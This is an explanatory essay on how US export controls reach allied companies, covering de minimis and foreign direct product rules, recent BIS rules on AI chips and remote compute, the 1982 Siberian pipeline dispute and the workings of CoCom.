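# US technology controls that divided allies, and the conditions for shared rules on AI chips and models

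## How US technology controls reach companies in allied countries

An export control requires a company to get government permission, called a licence, before it sends a good, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. The United States has run such controls in peacetime since the 1940s, first mainly against the Soviet bloc and today mainly against China. A control works only if the other suppliers join it. If a Dutch or Japanese firm sells a comparable machine, the target buys that one instead, so the American exporter loses the sale and the control fails. Washington can ask allied governments to write matching rules, which takes time and may fail, or it can apply its own rules to the allied firms directly. The second approach, called extraterritorial control because it applies to what foreign companies do outside US borders, is faster, but it can make governments less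 willing to cooperate when Washington needs their help with the next control.

Congress has known for decades that US export controls are less effective when other countries sell comparable goods. After the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and sometimes the only one, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service study (Casey, 2023). Other countries then rebuilt their industries, and by 1969 Congress required the President to consider foreign availability (whether the target could buy a comparable item elsewhere) before controlling a product. In the policy section of the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, Congress declared multilateral controls "most effective" and unilateral controls on widely available goods generally less so. The Act requires the President to seek the cooperation of other governments,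 but also to control re-exports "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". Re-exports are shipments from one foreign country to another of US-origin items or of items containing controlled US parts.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

The 2018 Act gave the executive branch its first permanent authority to control exports without a declared emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that authority to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also decides on licences, keeps the lists of controlled goods and restricted buyers, and investigates violations in the US and abroad.

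A firm first asks whether its item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. If so, the firm then asks whether this sale, to this buyer in this country, needs a licence. Many items are subject to the EAR but need no licence. Allied governments tend to object to the first step, because that is where a US agency asserts authority over a European or Japanese product. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS claims jurisdiction over everything inside the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, foreign goods with enough controlled US content, and certain foreign goods made with US technology.

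The Treasury Department runs most US sanctions, which are separate from export controls. Export controls apply, roughly, to particular items, while sanctions apply to a target such as a country or company and can cover loans, insurance and investment as well as goods. The two overlap for foreign goods going to Iran, where Treasury has its own test of American content, set out in *Reexportation by non-U.S. persons of certain foreign-made products*. American goods must make up less than 10 per cent of the value under Treasury's test, but Commerce accepts 10 per cent or less, so a machine at exactly 10 per cent passes only the Commerce test.

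### One machine and the routes that reach it

An invented example shows how the routes interact. A European-owned company in an allied European country makes a machine that deposits thin films on silicon wafers and sells it for $10 million. The machine's American parts are worth $1.8 million, or 18 per cent of the price. Parts worth $1.2 million, or 12 per cent of the price, would need a US licence if shipped to China on their own; the rest are ordinary cables and fasteners. One of the American parts is a chip on the control board, and the engineers designed the machine with American software. The company makes a basic model and an advanced one, whose parts cost the same, and wants to sell to a chip factory in China.

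Ownership matters little for this sale because the export regulations attach mainly to items. It would matter a great deal if the firm had an American parent and the customer were in Cuba. Treasury's Cuba rules bind any company that Americans own or control, wherever it is organised, as Clark (1999) explained in *Dealing with U.S. Extraterritorial Sanctions and Foreign Countermeasures*. A Spanish bank with American owners, for example, could not guarantee a loan to a Cuban firm. When Clark wrote, the North Korea embargo was the only other one with this feature. Among companies, the rest bound only those chartered in the United States. Washington had also used ownership as a basis for its 1982 order against the Siberian gas pipeline. US law also restricts individual citizens wherever they work, so any US citizens the European firm employs may not support certain weapons programmes or foreign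 military-intelligence bodies.

A US-origin item stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, so if the firm resells an American pump as a spare, that is a re-export and no percentage applies. Once the pump is built into a foreign machine, the de minimis rule applies. The machine falls outside US jurisdiction on this test if controlled US content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value, or 10 per cent or less for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the firm counts only the parts that would need a licence for the machine's final destination, at fair market value, so the percentage for the same machine varies by destination. For China the figure is 12 per cent, which is under the 25 per cent limit, so the sale falls outside US jurisdiction on this test. For Iran nearly every American part counts, including the fasteners, so the figure is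 18 per cent, which is over the 10 per cent limit.

For some goods, the threshold for US content is zero. If the firm's advanced model is on the list of chipmaking tools that BIS worries about most, a single American chip of a controlled type puts the machine under US jurisdiction when it goes to China, unless an exclusion in the licensing rules applies. For one class of lithography machine (lithography prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer), the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. A BIS footnote records that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. This is convergence, in which allies adopt and enforce substantially the same controls under their own laws, and in return BIS drops this particular claim to jurisdiction.

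If the firm replaces the American chip with one from Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule can still cover the advanced model. This rule applies US controls to some foreign-made goods because US technology, software or equipment helped to make them, even if they contain no American parts. An item can fall under the rule if it is the "direct product" of US technology or software that the rule names, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. Each version of the rule also sets a condition on the item's destination or recipient.

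For the most advanced chipmaking tools going to China, BIS has extended the second branch to machines that merely contain a chip from such a plant. Almost all chip factories use American tools, so the Taiwanese chip has the same legal effect as the American one it replaced. The design software could also be enough by itself if it falls in one of the named categories. The exclusions apply here too, and an exporter in a country with matching controls may not need a US licence. But that exception is in American regulations, which BIS can rewrite.

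There are about ten versions of the rule. The one for advanced AI chips applies to chips going anywhere in the world. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide, but kept the chip rule's worldwide scope (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rescission also removed the control category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model.

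The customer's identity matters as well. The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign companies and people that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Listing adds a licence requirement only for items already subject to the regulations, so a plain listing of the Chinese factory would not affect the basic model, at 12 per cent. When BIS marks a buyer with one of certain footnotes, however, a special direct product rule applies, and the American design software can be enough to bring an item under the regulations. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the licence requirement behind the first of these footnotes, which BIS aimed at the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei, to August 2020. A later footnote covers chipmaking tools, including fairly ordinary ones, and the same provision covers any factory in China that makes advanced chips, whether or not BIS has listed its owner.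 The basic model can therefore go to a factory making older chips without a licence, but may need one to go to a neighbouring factory that makes advanced chips.

In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the change that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the change takes effect, the European firm will have to trace who owns its customers, including those in Europe.

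BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule. It does this through an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular foreign-made item is now subject to the regulations and needs a licence. Under the direct product rules, only two senior officials can give or direct such notice. They may do so orally, but a written version must follow within two working days. A European firm's lawful sale can therefore become unlawful as soon as the firm is notified, without any change to the published rules. A firm that has received no letter must still follow the general rules.

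US export controls also cover sharing knowledge, even when nothing is shipped. If an engineer in a European firm's California office shows controlled US technology or source code to a Chinese colleague, US law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. A look at a screen or a conversation can be enough. The same disclosure at the firm's European headquarters is a deemed re-export. BIS exempts many deemed re-exports, including releases to regular employees who are nationals only of a listed group of mostly allied countries, if the employer itself may have the technology. For other nationals, the employer may have to screen staff for contacts with arms-embargoed countries and show BIS the records on request, which is difficult under European employment law. It is a separate question whether hosted access to an AI model, meaning use over the internet while the weights stay on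 the provider's servers, counts as an export. That question became urgent with the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models.

Secondary sanctions, the last route, penalise a foreign firm for dealing with a sanctioned country, even if the deal involves no American parts or technology. Clark's example is the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that made large petroleum investments in either country. The European firm could remove every American part, chip and line of software from its product and still face sanctions over a sale to Iran. Washington does not formally regulate the sale, but it threatens the firm with consequences in the United States for doing business with Iran.

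All these routes start from a sale, an investment or a disclosure, but BIS has recently begun to control how chips are used. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, the owner or operator of a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre starts to supply significant compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applies even if the chips arrived lawfully for another purpose. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of chip capability, added up across linked sites, with no de minimis exemption. BIS also put pressure on governments by announcing that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and listing possible consequences for them, including import restrictions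 and a lower status in the US licensing system.

### Whether the United States is entitled to do this

Under international law, a state should have an accepted ground for regulating conduct, and four are relevant here. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, and it may regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. More controversially, it may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, a ground that American courts developed largely in antitrust cases. It may also regulate foreign acts that threaten its security. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency.

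The hypothetical machine fits the first two bases poorly, because it is on European soil and its maker is a European company. An American parent would change little, since a company ordinarily has the nationality of the state under whose law it was organised, as Clark points out. The only apparent basis Clark found for arguing that re-export controls are consistent with international law was the US origin of the item or its parts. Some American lawyers had also argued that foreign buyers consent to the controls, since buyers of sensitive goods sign statements promising to respect US rules. Clark found this argument weak because no such statements exist for most re-exports. He gives the example of a Spanish firm selling American bottling equipment to Cuba.

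If US origin is the best argument, the direct product rule is harder to defend than the de minimis rule, because the machine with the Taiwanese chip may contain nothing of US origin. The United States then has to rely on arguments about effects and protection. In the data-centre rule, BIS argues that companies in countries of concern could use the compute to develop weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyber-espionage against the United States. In the press release for the rule, BIS (2026) said it also wanted to stop firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. This argument has some merit, since firms can easily evade a control that ends at the first border by shipping through another country. But the protective ground was meant for a fairly narrow set of threats, and if it covers any product that might strengthen a rival's army, few products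 would seem to fall outside it.

Allies usually reply by appealing to sovereignty. They argue that goods have no nationality, and that a pump a European company has bought is subject to European law. In *Extraterritorial sanctions on trade and investments and European responses*, a study for the European Parliament, Stoll, Blockmans and colleagues (2020) object that Washington tries to prescribe the conduct of EU companies "without even asking for consent". They were writing about sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Russia, where the EU disagreed with the policy as well as the method.

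That disagreement probably matters more than the legal theory. Clark noticed that US controls with a national security purpose caused much less trouble than those with a foreign policy purpose, although both reached foreign firms. He presumed that the developed countries agreed that somebody had to control weapons-related goods. The embargo on Iraq also caused less friction than the others, because it matched United Nations sanctions. These are one lawyer's observation and presumption from the 1990s, but they suggest that allies tolerate a good deal of extraterritorial reach when they share the aim, and object on grounds of sovereignty when they don't.

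Disputes over these measures rarely end in a judgment. Clark reported that by 1999 nobody had pursued a trade dispute over them to a decision. BIS takes the position that complying with either US or foreign law does not release a firm from the other, which leaves the firm to deal with any conflict between the two.

### What an ally can do about it

The simplest response is to comply. A company with large American sales will often do so whatever its own government thinks, because it alone would bear the losses from defying the controls. Stoll and colleagues found that US sanctions on Iran caused large losses for individual European firms, but they did not find that the extraterritorial features added significantly to the overall macroeconomic effect of sanctions. A government looking at its national accounts may therefore find the measures tolerable even when a particular exporter loses its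 best market.

Allied governments can negotiate an exemption or a common control that replaces the American one. The lithography exit is an example of a deal that was written into the regulations. Other deals can stall because the White House needs Congress to carry them out. In May 1998 the United States and the European Union reached an understanding on the Cuba and Iran sanctions, but key parts of it depended on Congress changing the law, and Clark rated the chances of that as minimal.

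A third response is to forbid compliance. A blocking statute makes it illegal for a country's firms to obey specified foreign laws and denies those laws effect in its courts. In March 1997, Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary was selling Cuban-made clothing. US authorities demanded that it stop, while Canadian authorities demanded that it continue or face a fine of up to C$1.5 million. The company took the clothes off the shelves, then put them back within two weeks. Clark supposed that it had compared the two risks and found the Canadian one worse. If he was right, a blocking statute works when the penalty at home outweighs the US penalty, a condition that is hard to meet for a firm with most of its money in the United States.

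Allies can also retaliate. Stoll and colleagues examined options including complaints at the World Trade Organization and retaliatory financial sanctions. Both are risky to use against a country that also guarantees the ally's defence.

Finally, firms can design out US inputs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats this as the standard way in which unilateral controls fail (CNAS 2020). It argues that unless the controlled item gives an inherent or scarce military or intelligence advantage, the control creates an incentive to develop and make it elsewhere, and the target gets it anyway. The strength of that incentive depends on which rule the firm is trying to escape. Escaping the de minimis rule alone would cost a modest amount. To cut the US content of the invented machine from 18 per cent to just under 10 for an Iranian customer, the firm would have to replace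 a little over $800,000 worth of American parts. But the direct product rule also has an Iran version, so the firm might need new design software too, and perhaps a way of making the machine without American-derived equipment in its own plant. To sell the advanced model to a Chinese customer, it would need chips from a factory with no American-derived tools, which it would struggle to find. BIS has made designing out US inputs much harder, and an allied government that wants its companies to be able to do it now has to think about replacing whole stages of the supply chain.

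## The Siberian pipeline dispute, 1981 to 1982

In June 1982 President Reagan extended a US embargo on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to cover companies in Western Europe. Several had already signed contracts to equip a new Soviet gas pipeline. The order applied to some because they were subsidiaries of American companies and to others because they used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their firms, the firms began shipping, and Reagan lifted the order after less than five months.

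### The pipeline and General Electric's rotors

The pipeline was to run about 4,650 kilometres, from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to Uzhgorod on the Soviet Union's western border. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), a secret assessment since declassified, called it the largest East-West trade project to date. The assessment put its capacity at nearly 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year, for delivery to West Germany, France, Italy, Austria and other countries over 25 years. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, gave the planned figure as 40 billion.

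Western Europe would lend the Soviet Union money to buy European equipment and would then buy the gas. In July 1982 a group of banks led by Deutsche Bank agreed to lend 2.8 billion marks, about $1.1 billion, to cover 85 per cent of the German orders, with a guarantee from the West German government. The stated interest rate was 7.8 per cent. Hardt and Gold estimated that the effective rate was closer to 9.6 per cent, because the Soviet buyers were paying more than the market price for the compressors, but this was still below the rate at which London banks lent to each other. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983), a lawyer's account of the dispute, reports that American officials disagreed over sanctions but that all sides disliked the cheap loans.

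Gas loses pressure as it moves along a pipe, so stations on the route must recompress it. The plan included 41 stations, with 125 gas turbines to drive the compressors. Nuovo Pignone of Italy had orders for 57 turbines, AEG-Kanis of West Germany for 47 and John Brown of Scotland for 21. All three built the turbines to a General Electric (GE) design and relied on GE for the rotor, the turbine's spinning core.

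This dependence gave Washington its leverage. Alsthom-Atlantique of France was the only company in Western Europe licensed to make the rotors, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 from it in November 1981. If Washington could stop both GE and Alsthom, the turbine makers would have only the 20 or so rotor sets that GE had already delivered. They also needed GE for other business. According to a cable in the Reagan Library's *Sanctions* file, a declassified White House folder, AEG officials told American diplomats that their single manufacturing agreement with GE also covered larger turbines, so a quarrel over the pipeline would put far more business at risk.

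European governments wanted the gas mainly to reduce their dependence on OPEC oil. The CIA estimated that Soviet gas would supply only about 3 per cent of Western Europe's total energy once the pipeline was finished, though nearly a quarter of its gas by 1990. The gas was also fairly cheap. The equipment orders supported relatively few jobs, perhaps several tens of thousands across the four supplier countries, but most were in depressed industries and regions at a time of near-record unemployment. European leaders also thought that trade made Soviet behaviour more responsible.

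The Reagan administration thought that Moscow could threaten to cut off gas to NATO members in a crisis. It also wanted to deny the Soviet Union hard currency that could pay for Western technology. American agencies' estimates of these earnings differed widely. Hardt and Gold reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. The CIA expected the pipeline deal to bring in about $5 billion a year in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had repaid its loans. The administration proposed American coal and more nuclear power as substitutes, but the West Germans found the offer inadequate.

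### From martial law to the Versailles summit

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law and imprisoned leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and announced sanctions on 29 December. The United States already controlled exports of equipment for finding and producing oil and gas, and the new rules added equipment for refining them and moving them through pipelines. In January GE announced that the US government had refused it a licence to export $175 million worth of rotors and other parts.

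The December rules applied to American exporters. They also covered products made abroad with American technology, but only if the technology left the United States after the rules took effect. GE had given Alsthom its drawings and specifications in 1980, so Alsthom could still make rotors for the Soviet Union.

The allies promised not to undermine these sanctions, first at a meeting of European Community foreign ministers on 4 January 1982 and then at NATO a week later. The promise had little effect. On 13 January Otto Lambsdorff, the West German economics minister, told the cabinet that it applied only to new contracts, and only where an American firm was the prime contractor. GE was a subcontractor, so on this reading the promise did not cover the German compressor deal. Ten days later the French gas utility signed its purchase contract.

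The administration made some progress on credit. In late January most Community members agreed in principle to seek higher minimum interest rates on Soviet loans, although the change needed agreement from the wider group of industrial countries in the OECD. Hardt and Gold describe the administration as still trying to persuade European leaders before the Versailles economic summit in early June. The summit did not settle the dispute, and within two weeks Reagan stopped trying to persuade them and moved to compel them.

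### The June order and the contracts it broke

Reagan announced the new order on 18 June, and the Commerce Department put it into effect on 22 June. It barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from selling the Soviet Union any oil and gas equipment, including equipment with no American content. It also barred other foreign firms from selling the Soviet Union products made with American technology if they were still paying to license the technology or had agreed to obey American export rules, no matter when the technology had left the United States.

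When Alsthom bought the rotor technology, the United States did not control products made with it. Alsthom had also signed its Soviet contract before the December sanctions, but the June order made fulfilling that contract a violation. The United States had previously claimed authority over foreign products made with its technology, but only by asking for written assurances when the technology was exported. Perlow called the lack of any such notice in June "quite extraordinary".

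Washington's own lawyers doubted part of its legal case. In August the senior legal officers of the State, Defense, Commerce and Treasury departments and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel produced a joint analysis, which is in the Reagan Library file. They saw "a significant risk" that an American court would reject the retroactive claim over products of American technology, and they found no apparent support for it in international law. Roger Robinson of the National Security Council staff told his superior that, on this claim, the lawyers "imply we will lose." They thought the claim over subsidiaries was much stronger, because the 1979 Export Administration Act clearly allowed it.

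In its licence, Alsthom promised to keep informed of American export regulations and comply with them. According to an earlier memo in the same file, this promise was of little use. Alsthom would breach the agreement by violating valid controls, but the clause could not make invalid controls valid. GE would also struggle to show that the shipments had harmed it, and a French court was unlikely to help.

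*Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a student note on the dispute, concluded that Congress had clearly meant the Act to reach foreign subsidiaries and American-origin goods and technology. Perlow found the statute ambiguous and thought an American court might uphold the order, but he had little doubt that applying it to the European firms violated international law.

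The European Communities made a similar case in their formal protest that August, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). They made the usual sovereignty arguments and extended them from goods to technology. They also pointed out that the administration had issued the order under the foreign policy section of the 1979 Act rather than the national security section, which made it hard to defend as protection against a threat.

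The European Community's most awkward argument for Washington came from American law. Congress had passed anti-boycott rules because it objected to other governments using American companies to advance their foreign policies, and the Community said Washington was now doing the same with European companies. It also complained that the order offered no compensation for broken contracts. The earlier American embargoes on Iran and on grain for the Soviet Union had let firms complete existing contracts.

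### Four governments and five companies

The British government acted first, invoking the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a blocking statute, on 30 June. On 2 August it issued directions to four companies, three of them subsidiaries of American firms, and in September it added two more American-owned companies. The American lawyers read the directions as orders not to comply with the US controls, on pain of unlimited fines. Peter Rees, the trade minister, likewise told MPs in October that the directions prohibited the firms from complying with the American measures (Hansard, 1982). This at least removed any excuse in British law for failing to deliver, but contemporary accounts often go further and describe the directions as orders to deliver.

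The French government announced on 22 July that companies must honour their contracts. When Dresser Industries of Dallas told its subsidiary Dresser France to stop work, French officials used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services. The West German government said it had no power to order AEG-Kanis to deliver or not to deliver, but would welcome delivery. Italy's foreign minister said on 24 July that signed contracts would stand, and the leader of a small coalition party then threatened to bring down the government over the pipeline. Italian diplomats assured the Americans that nobody had yet told Nuovo Pignone to disobey the US controls.

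| Company | Pipeline work | Its government's position in 1982 | US denial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | 21 compressors | Requisition order, 23 August | 26 August |
| Creusot-Loire (France) | Joint contractor for 22 stations | Instruction to honour contracts, 22 July | 26 August |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 57 turbines; contractor for 19 stations | Statement that contracts would stand, 24 July | 4 September |
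| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Ban on obeying the US controls, 2 August | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 47 turbines | Approval of delivery, without an order | 5 October |

The legal form mattered because a European firm might argue in an American court that its own government had compelled it to ship. The American lawyers thought this defence, untried in export control cases, would require real legal compulsion. In mid-August they believed only Britain had imposed it.

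CIA analysts judged that most of the companies would probably have obeyed the American sanctions if their governments had not intervened. Alsthom's Soviet contract was worth less than 3 per cent of its annual sales, and it did not want to damage a 20-year relationship with GE. But losing the contract would have bankrupted John Brown's turbine subsidiary, which had 1,700 jobs, and an American blacklisting might have done the same. John Brown's managers regarded London's order as the second-best outcome, after American permission to ship, because it might let them claim damages from the British government.

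### The denial orders and the courts

On 26 August the Soviet ship *Borodine* left Le Havre with three Dresser France compressors. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the Commerce Department applied two hours later for an order denying Dresser France all American exports, and got it the same day. Creusot-Loire received a similar order for its part in the shipment.

Reagan had approved denial orders as the first response to such shipments, but within days his officials were narrowing them. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, advised him to cut John Brown off only from American oil and gas equipment and technology, keeping a heavier penalty in reserve. Officials also feared that a full ban would badly damage John Brown and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. The administration applied the narrower version to the British, Italian and German firms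 and rewrote the French orders to match. Malcolm Baldrige, the Commerce Secretary, estimated that the orders would cost each of the first four firms between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million. The orders did little to protect the embargo, and a senior executive at Dresser Industries said the restrictions "won't affect the pipeline order at all".

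Dresser and Dresser France went to court in Washington, arguing that the Act gave foreign policy controls a narrower reach than national security controls, that no earlier control had applied retroactively in this way, and that French law had forced the shipment. The government replied that Dresser France had acted in bad faith by encouraging the French authorities to issue the requisition order. The court refused two requests for a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. When refusing the first request, the judge found that Dresser had shown neither irreparable damage nor a reasonable chance of winning. Reagan lifted the controls before any American court had decided whether they were lawful.

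A Dutch court did rule on that question, in a case unrelated to the pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments for surveying underground rock, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because the June order covered exploration equipment as well as pipeline parts. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a brief for law students, sets out these facts. The published case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists nationality, protection of the state and effects on the United States among the grounds at issue. On 17 September 1982, the District Court at The Hague held that none of the grounds justified applying the embargo to a Dutch company, and it ordered Sensor to deliver. An American subsidiary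 in the Netherlands could now lose in court for obeying the US embargo, although the Dutch government had issued no order like Britain's.

### Why the embargo failed

One explanation, plainly right for some equipment, is that the Soviet Union could buy the same things elsewhere. Before the December sanctions, Caterpillar had received an American licence to sell the Soviet Union 200 pipelayers, the machines that lower pipe into a trench, though not for the export pipeline. After the sanctions, Japan allowed Komatsu to complete a sale of similar machines, and Hardt and Gold counted 900 pipelayers in Komatsu's two Soviet contracts.

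The turbines were harder to replace. In August 1982 the CIA ranked the likely Soviet choices. The first was to use Alsthom's rotors, the second to get Western help making rotors for a Soviet turbine, and the third to redesign the stations around smaller turbines or other engines. Moscow would have much difficulty only if it relied mainly on Soviet resources. The best substitutes were therefore in allied countries, and the Soviet Union could get them only if the allied governments let their firms sell.

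Even full allied cooperation would not have stopped Soviet gas deliveries. The CIA expected Moscow to meet its delivery commitments through the 1980s, beginning in late 1984 with existing pipelines, which had at least 6 billion cubic metres of spare capacity a year. It expected the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year later than without the sanctions, while the administration told Congress that the delay could be up to two years. The CIA thought that if the Soviet Union lost all Western compressor equipment and rushed to finish the line anyway, it might give up about 30 billion cubic metres of gas production in 1985, roughly 5 per cent of planned output. That loss would have been significant, but unlikely to change Soviet policy in Poland.

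The dispute had a precedent in the Kennedy years, when the United States pressed West Germany into cancelling contracts to supply wide-diameter pipe for an earlier Soviet pipeline. Perlow repeats a story from George Ball, then a senior State Department official, that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for forcing the Soviet Union to build its own pipe factories. The ambassador was exaggerating, because although the embargo had encouraged the Soviet Union to develop a substitute, its factories still could not mass-produce pipe of the right quality in 1980. By the end of that year, the Soviet network contained about 17,000 kilometres of imported large-diameter pipe.

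Another explanation is that Washington was asking its allies to pay for its policy. Reagan had ended the American grain embargo in 1981, and American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union throughout the pipeline dispute. There was an economic case for treating grain and the pipeline differently, since grain purchases used up Soviet hard currency while the pipeline would earn it. But this argument was unlikely to persuade a turbine worker in Glasgow, and it did not explain why American farmers could keep their Soviet customers while European manufacturers had to break signed contracts. American companies also lost sales, including $175 million in blocked GE exports, but European losses fell on weaker companies. AEG-Kanis's parent, with 96,000 employees, was close to collapse when the order came and filed for receivership in August.

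The allies also disagreed about the danger of relying on Soviet gas. European governments considered the Soviet Union a more reliable supplier than some OPEC members, and they thought they could cope with a complete cut-off by saving energy, switching fuels and drawing on stocks. West Germany said it had arranged nearly complete backup supplies. The turbines that Washington restricted were not on the list of strategic goods that the allies had agreed to control together through CoCom, their coordinating committee.

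The purpose of the sanctions also kept changing. Officially, the United States imposed them in response to martial law in Poland, to promote reconciliation there. In Perlow's account, the administration's main concern shifted over the winter to East-West trade as a whole, as officials who wanted to squeeze the Soviet economy gained influence. Some in Washington hoped to stop the pipeline, while others thought the allies would build it anyway and wanted to concentrate on backup supplies and stricter loans. European governments could not tell what they had to do to get the sanctions lifted, or whether Washington would then ask for something else.

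These explanations overlap, but comparing December with June helps separate them. The Polish crisis, the pipeline and the disagreement about Soviet gas were the same in both months. In December Washington restricted American exporters, and the allies disliked the policy but promised not to undermine it. In June Washington tried to control European companies and cancel their existing contracts, and the allies organised open defiance. European support for the December policy was weak, as Lambsdorff's reading of the promise showed, so the embargo would probably have leaked anyway. But the June order's extension to European companies seems to have caused the confrontation between governments.

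### The November settlement

On 13 November 1982, with martial law still in force in Poland, Reagan announced that he was lifting the sanctions and that the allies had reached "substantial agreement" on economic policy towards the Soviet bloc. He said the allies would curb credits and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternative energy sources. Three hours later the French foreign ministry declared that France was "not a party" to the agreement. French officials had always said that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should drop them without conditions, and they objected to an announcement that made lifting them look like part of a bargain.

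Supporters of the sanctions could argue that without them, European governments would have had little reason to discuss energy dependence, cheap loans or technology transfer with Washington. There was some sign that European positions were shifting while the sanctions were in force. In September Manfred Wörner, a leading West German Christian Democrat, proposed that the allies lend to the Soviet Union only on market terms, tighten controls on advanced technology through CoCom and set up permanent consultation on East-West trade. Richard Pipes, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, welcomed the statement and warned that softening the sanctions would undercut Washington's German friends.

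The timing weakens this reading. Wörner's party had already called for economic sanctions against Poland and the Soviet Union in January, before the June order, and the European move towards more expensive credit also began that month. The order may have made those discussions more urgent, but it did not start them. It also made cooperation harder. The American lawyers warned that using further export controls against the allies could disrupt efforts to tighten CoCom's rules on militarily important technology.

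The settlement left the existing pipeline contracts in place, and gas began to flow under them in 1984. In May 1983 ministers from the industrial countries in the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid undue dependence on any single gas supplier, but they set no ceiling on Soviet gas. The United States went back to pursuing technology controls through CoCom, where it needed the consent of the governments it had just tried to overrule.

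## CoCom and the Toshiba affair: Cold War controls that allies shared

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. They set it up in November 1949 and kept it until March 1994, and they followed most of its decisions although no treaty required them to. In 1987 Americans learned that a Japanese company and a Norwegian one had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. Congress was furious, and Washington again put pressure on allied governments over their firms' sales to Moscow. Unlike in the pipeline dispute, those governments punished the firms and tightened their own laws.

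### How the committee worked

CoCom began meeting in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in the 1980s and Australia in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. The committee then had 17 members, including every NATO country except Iceland. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

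*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for Congress, is one of the fullest public accounts of how CoCom worked. The Office doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing, and a CIA note described it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. Members kept the meetings and lists secret, partly to avoid opposition at home. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal body, because other governments, especially France's, would not publicly admit to belonging. CoCom had a permanent staff of only about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a law journal article.

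The members kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The industrial list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and advanced machine tools, and it took up most of the committee's time. In the 1970s it had three grades. Members needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive items. They could sell items in the second grade up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest in any quantity if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

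A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could then request an exception at the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could veto the request. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Another 176 were still pending, often because Washington was slow to reply. The United States was the strictest member, but it also submitted 419 of that year's requests, largely because American firms led the world in computers.

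Each government enforced CoCom's decisions through its own laws, customs officers and courts, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. A government could declare a sale in its national interest and go ahead despite a refusal. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments did not bring awkward cases to the committee. Wrubel gives the example of Cyril Bath, an American firm that applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government first refused, then supported the sale because a French firm was already supplying similar presses. But the French had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so the committee rejected the American sale.

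### Why the allies accepted it, and where they fought

Washington had a lot of leverage at the start. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but no president ever did. American officials sometimes approved an ally's exception request to avoid having to consider cutting off its aid.

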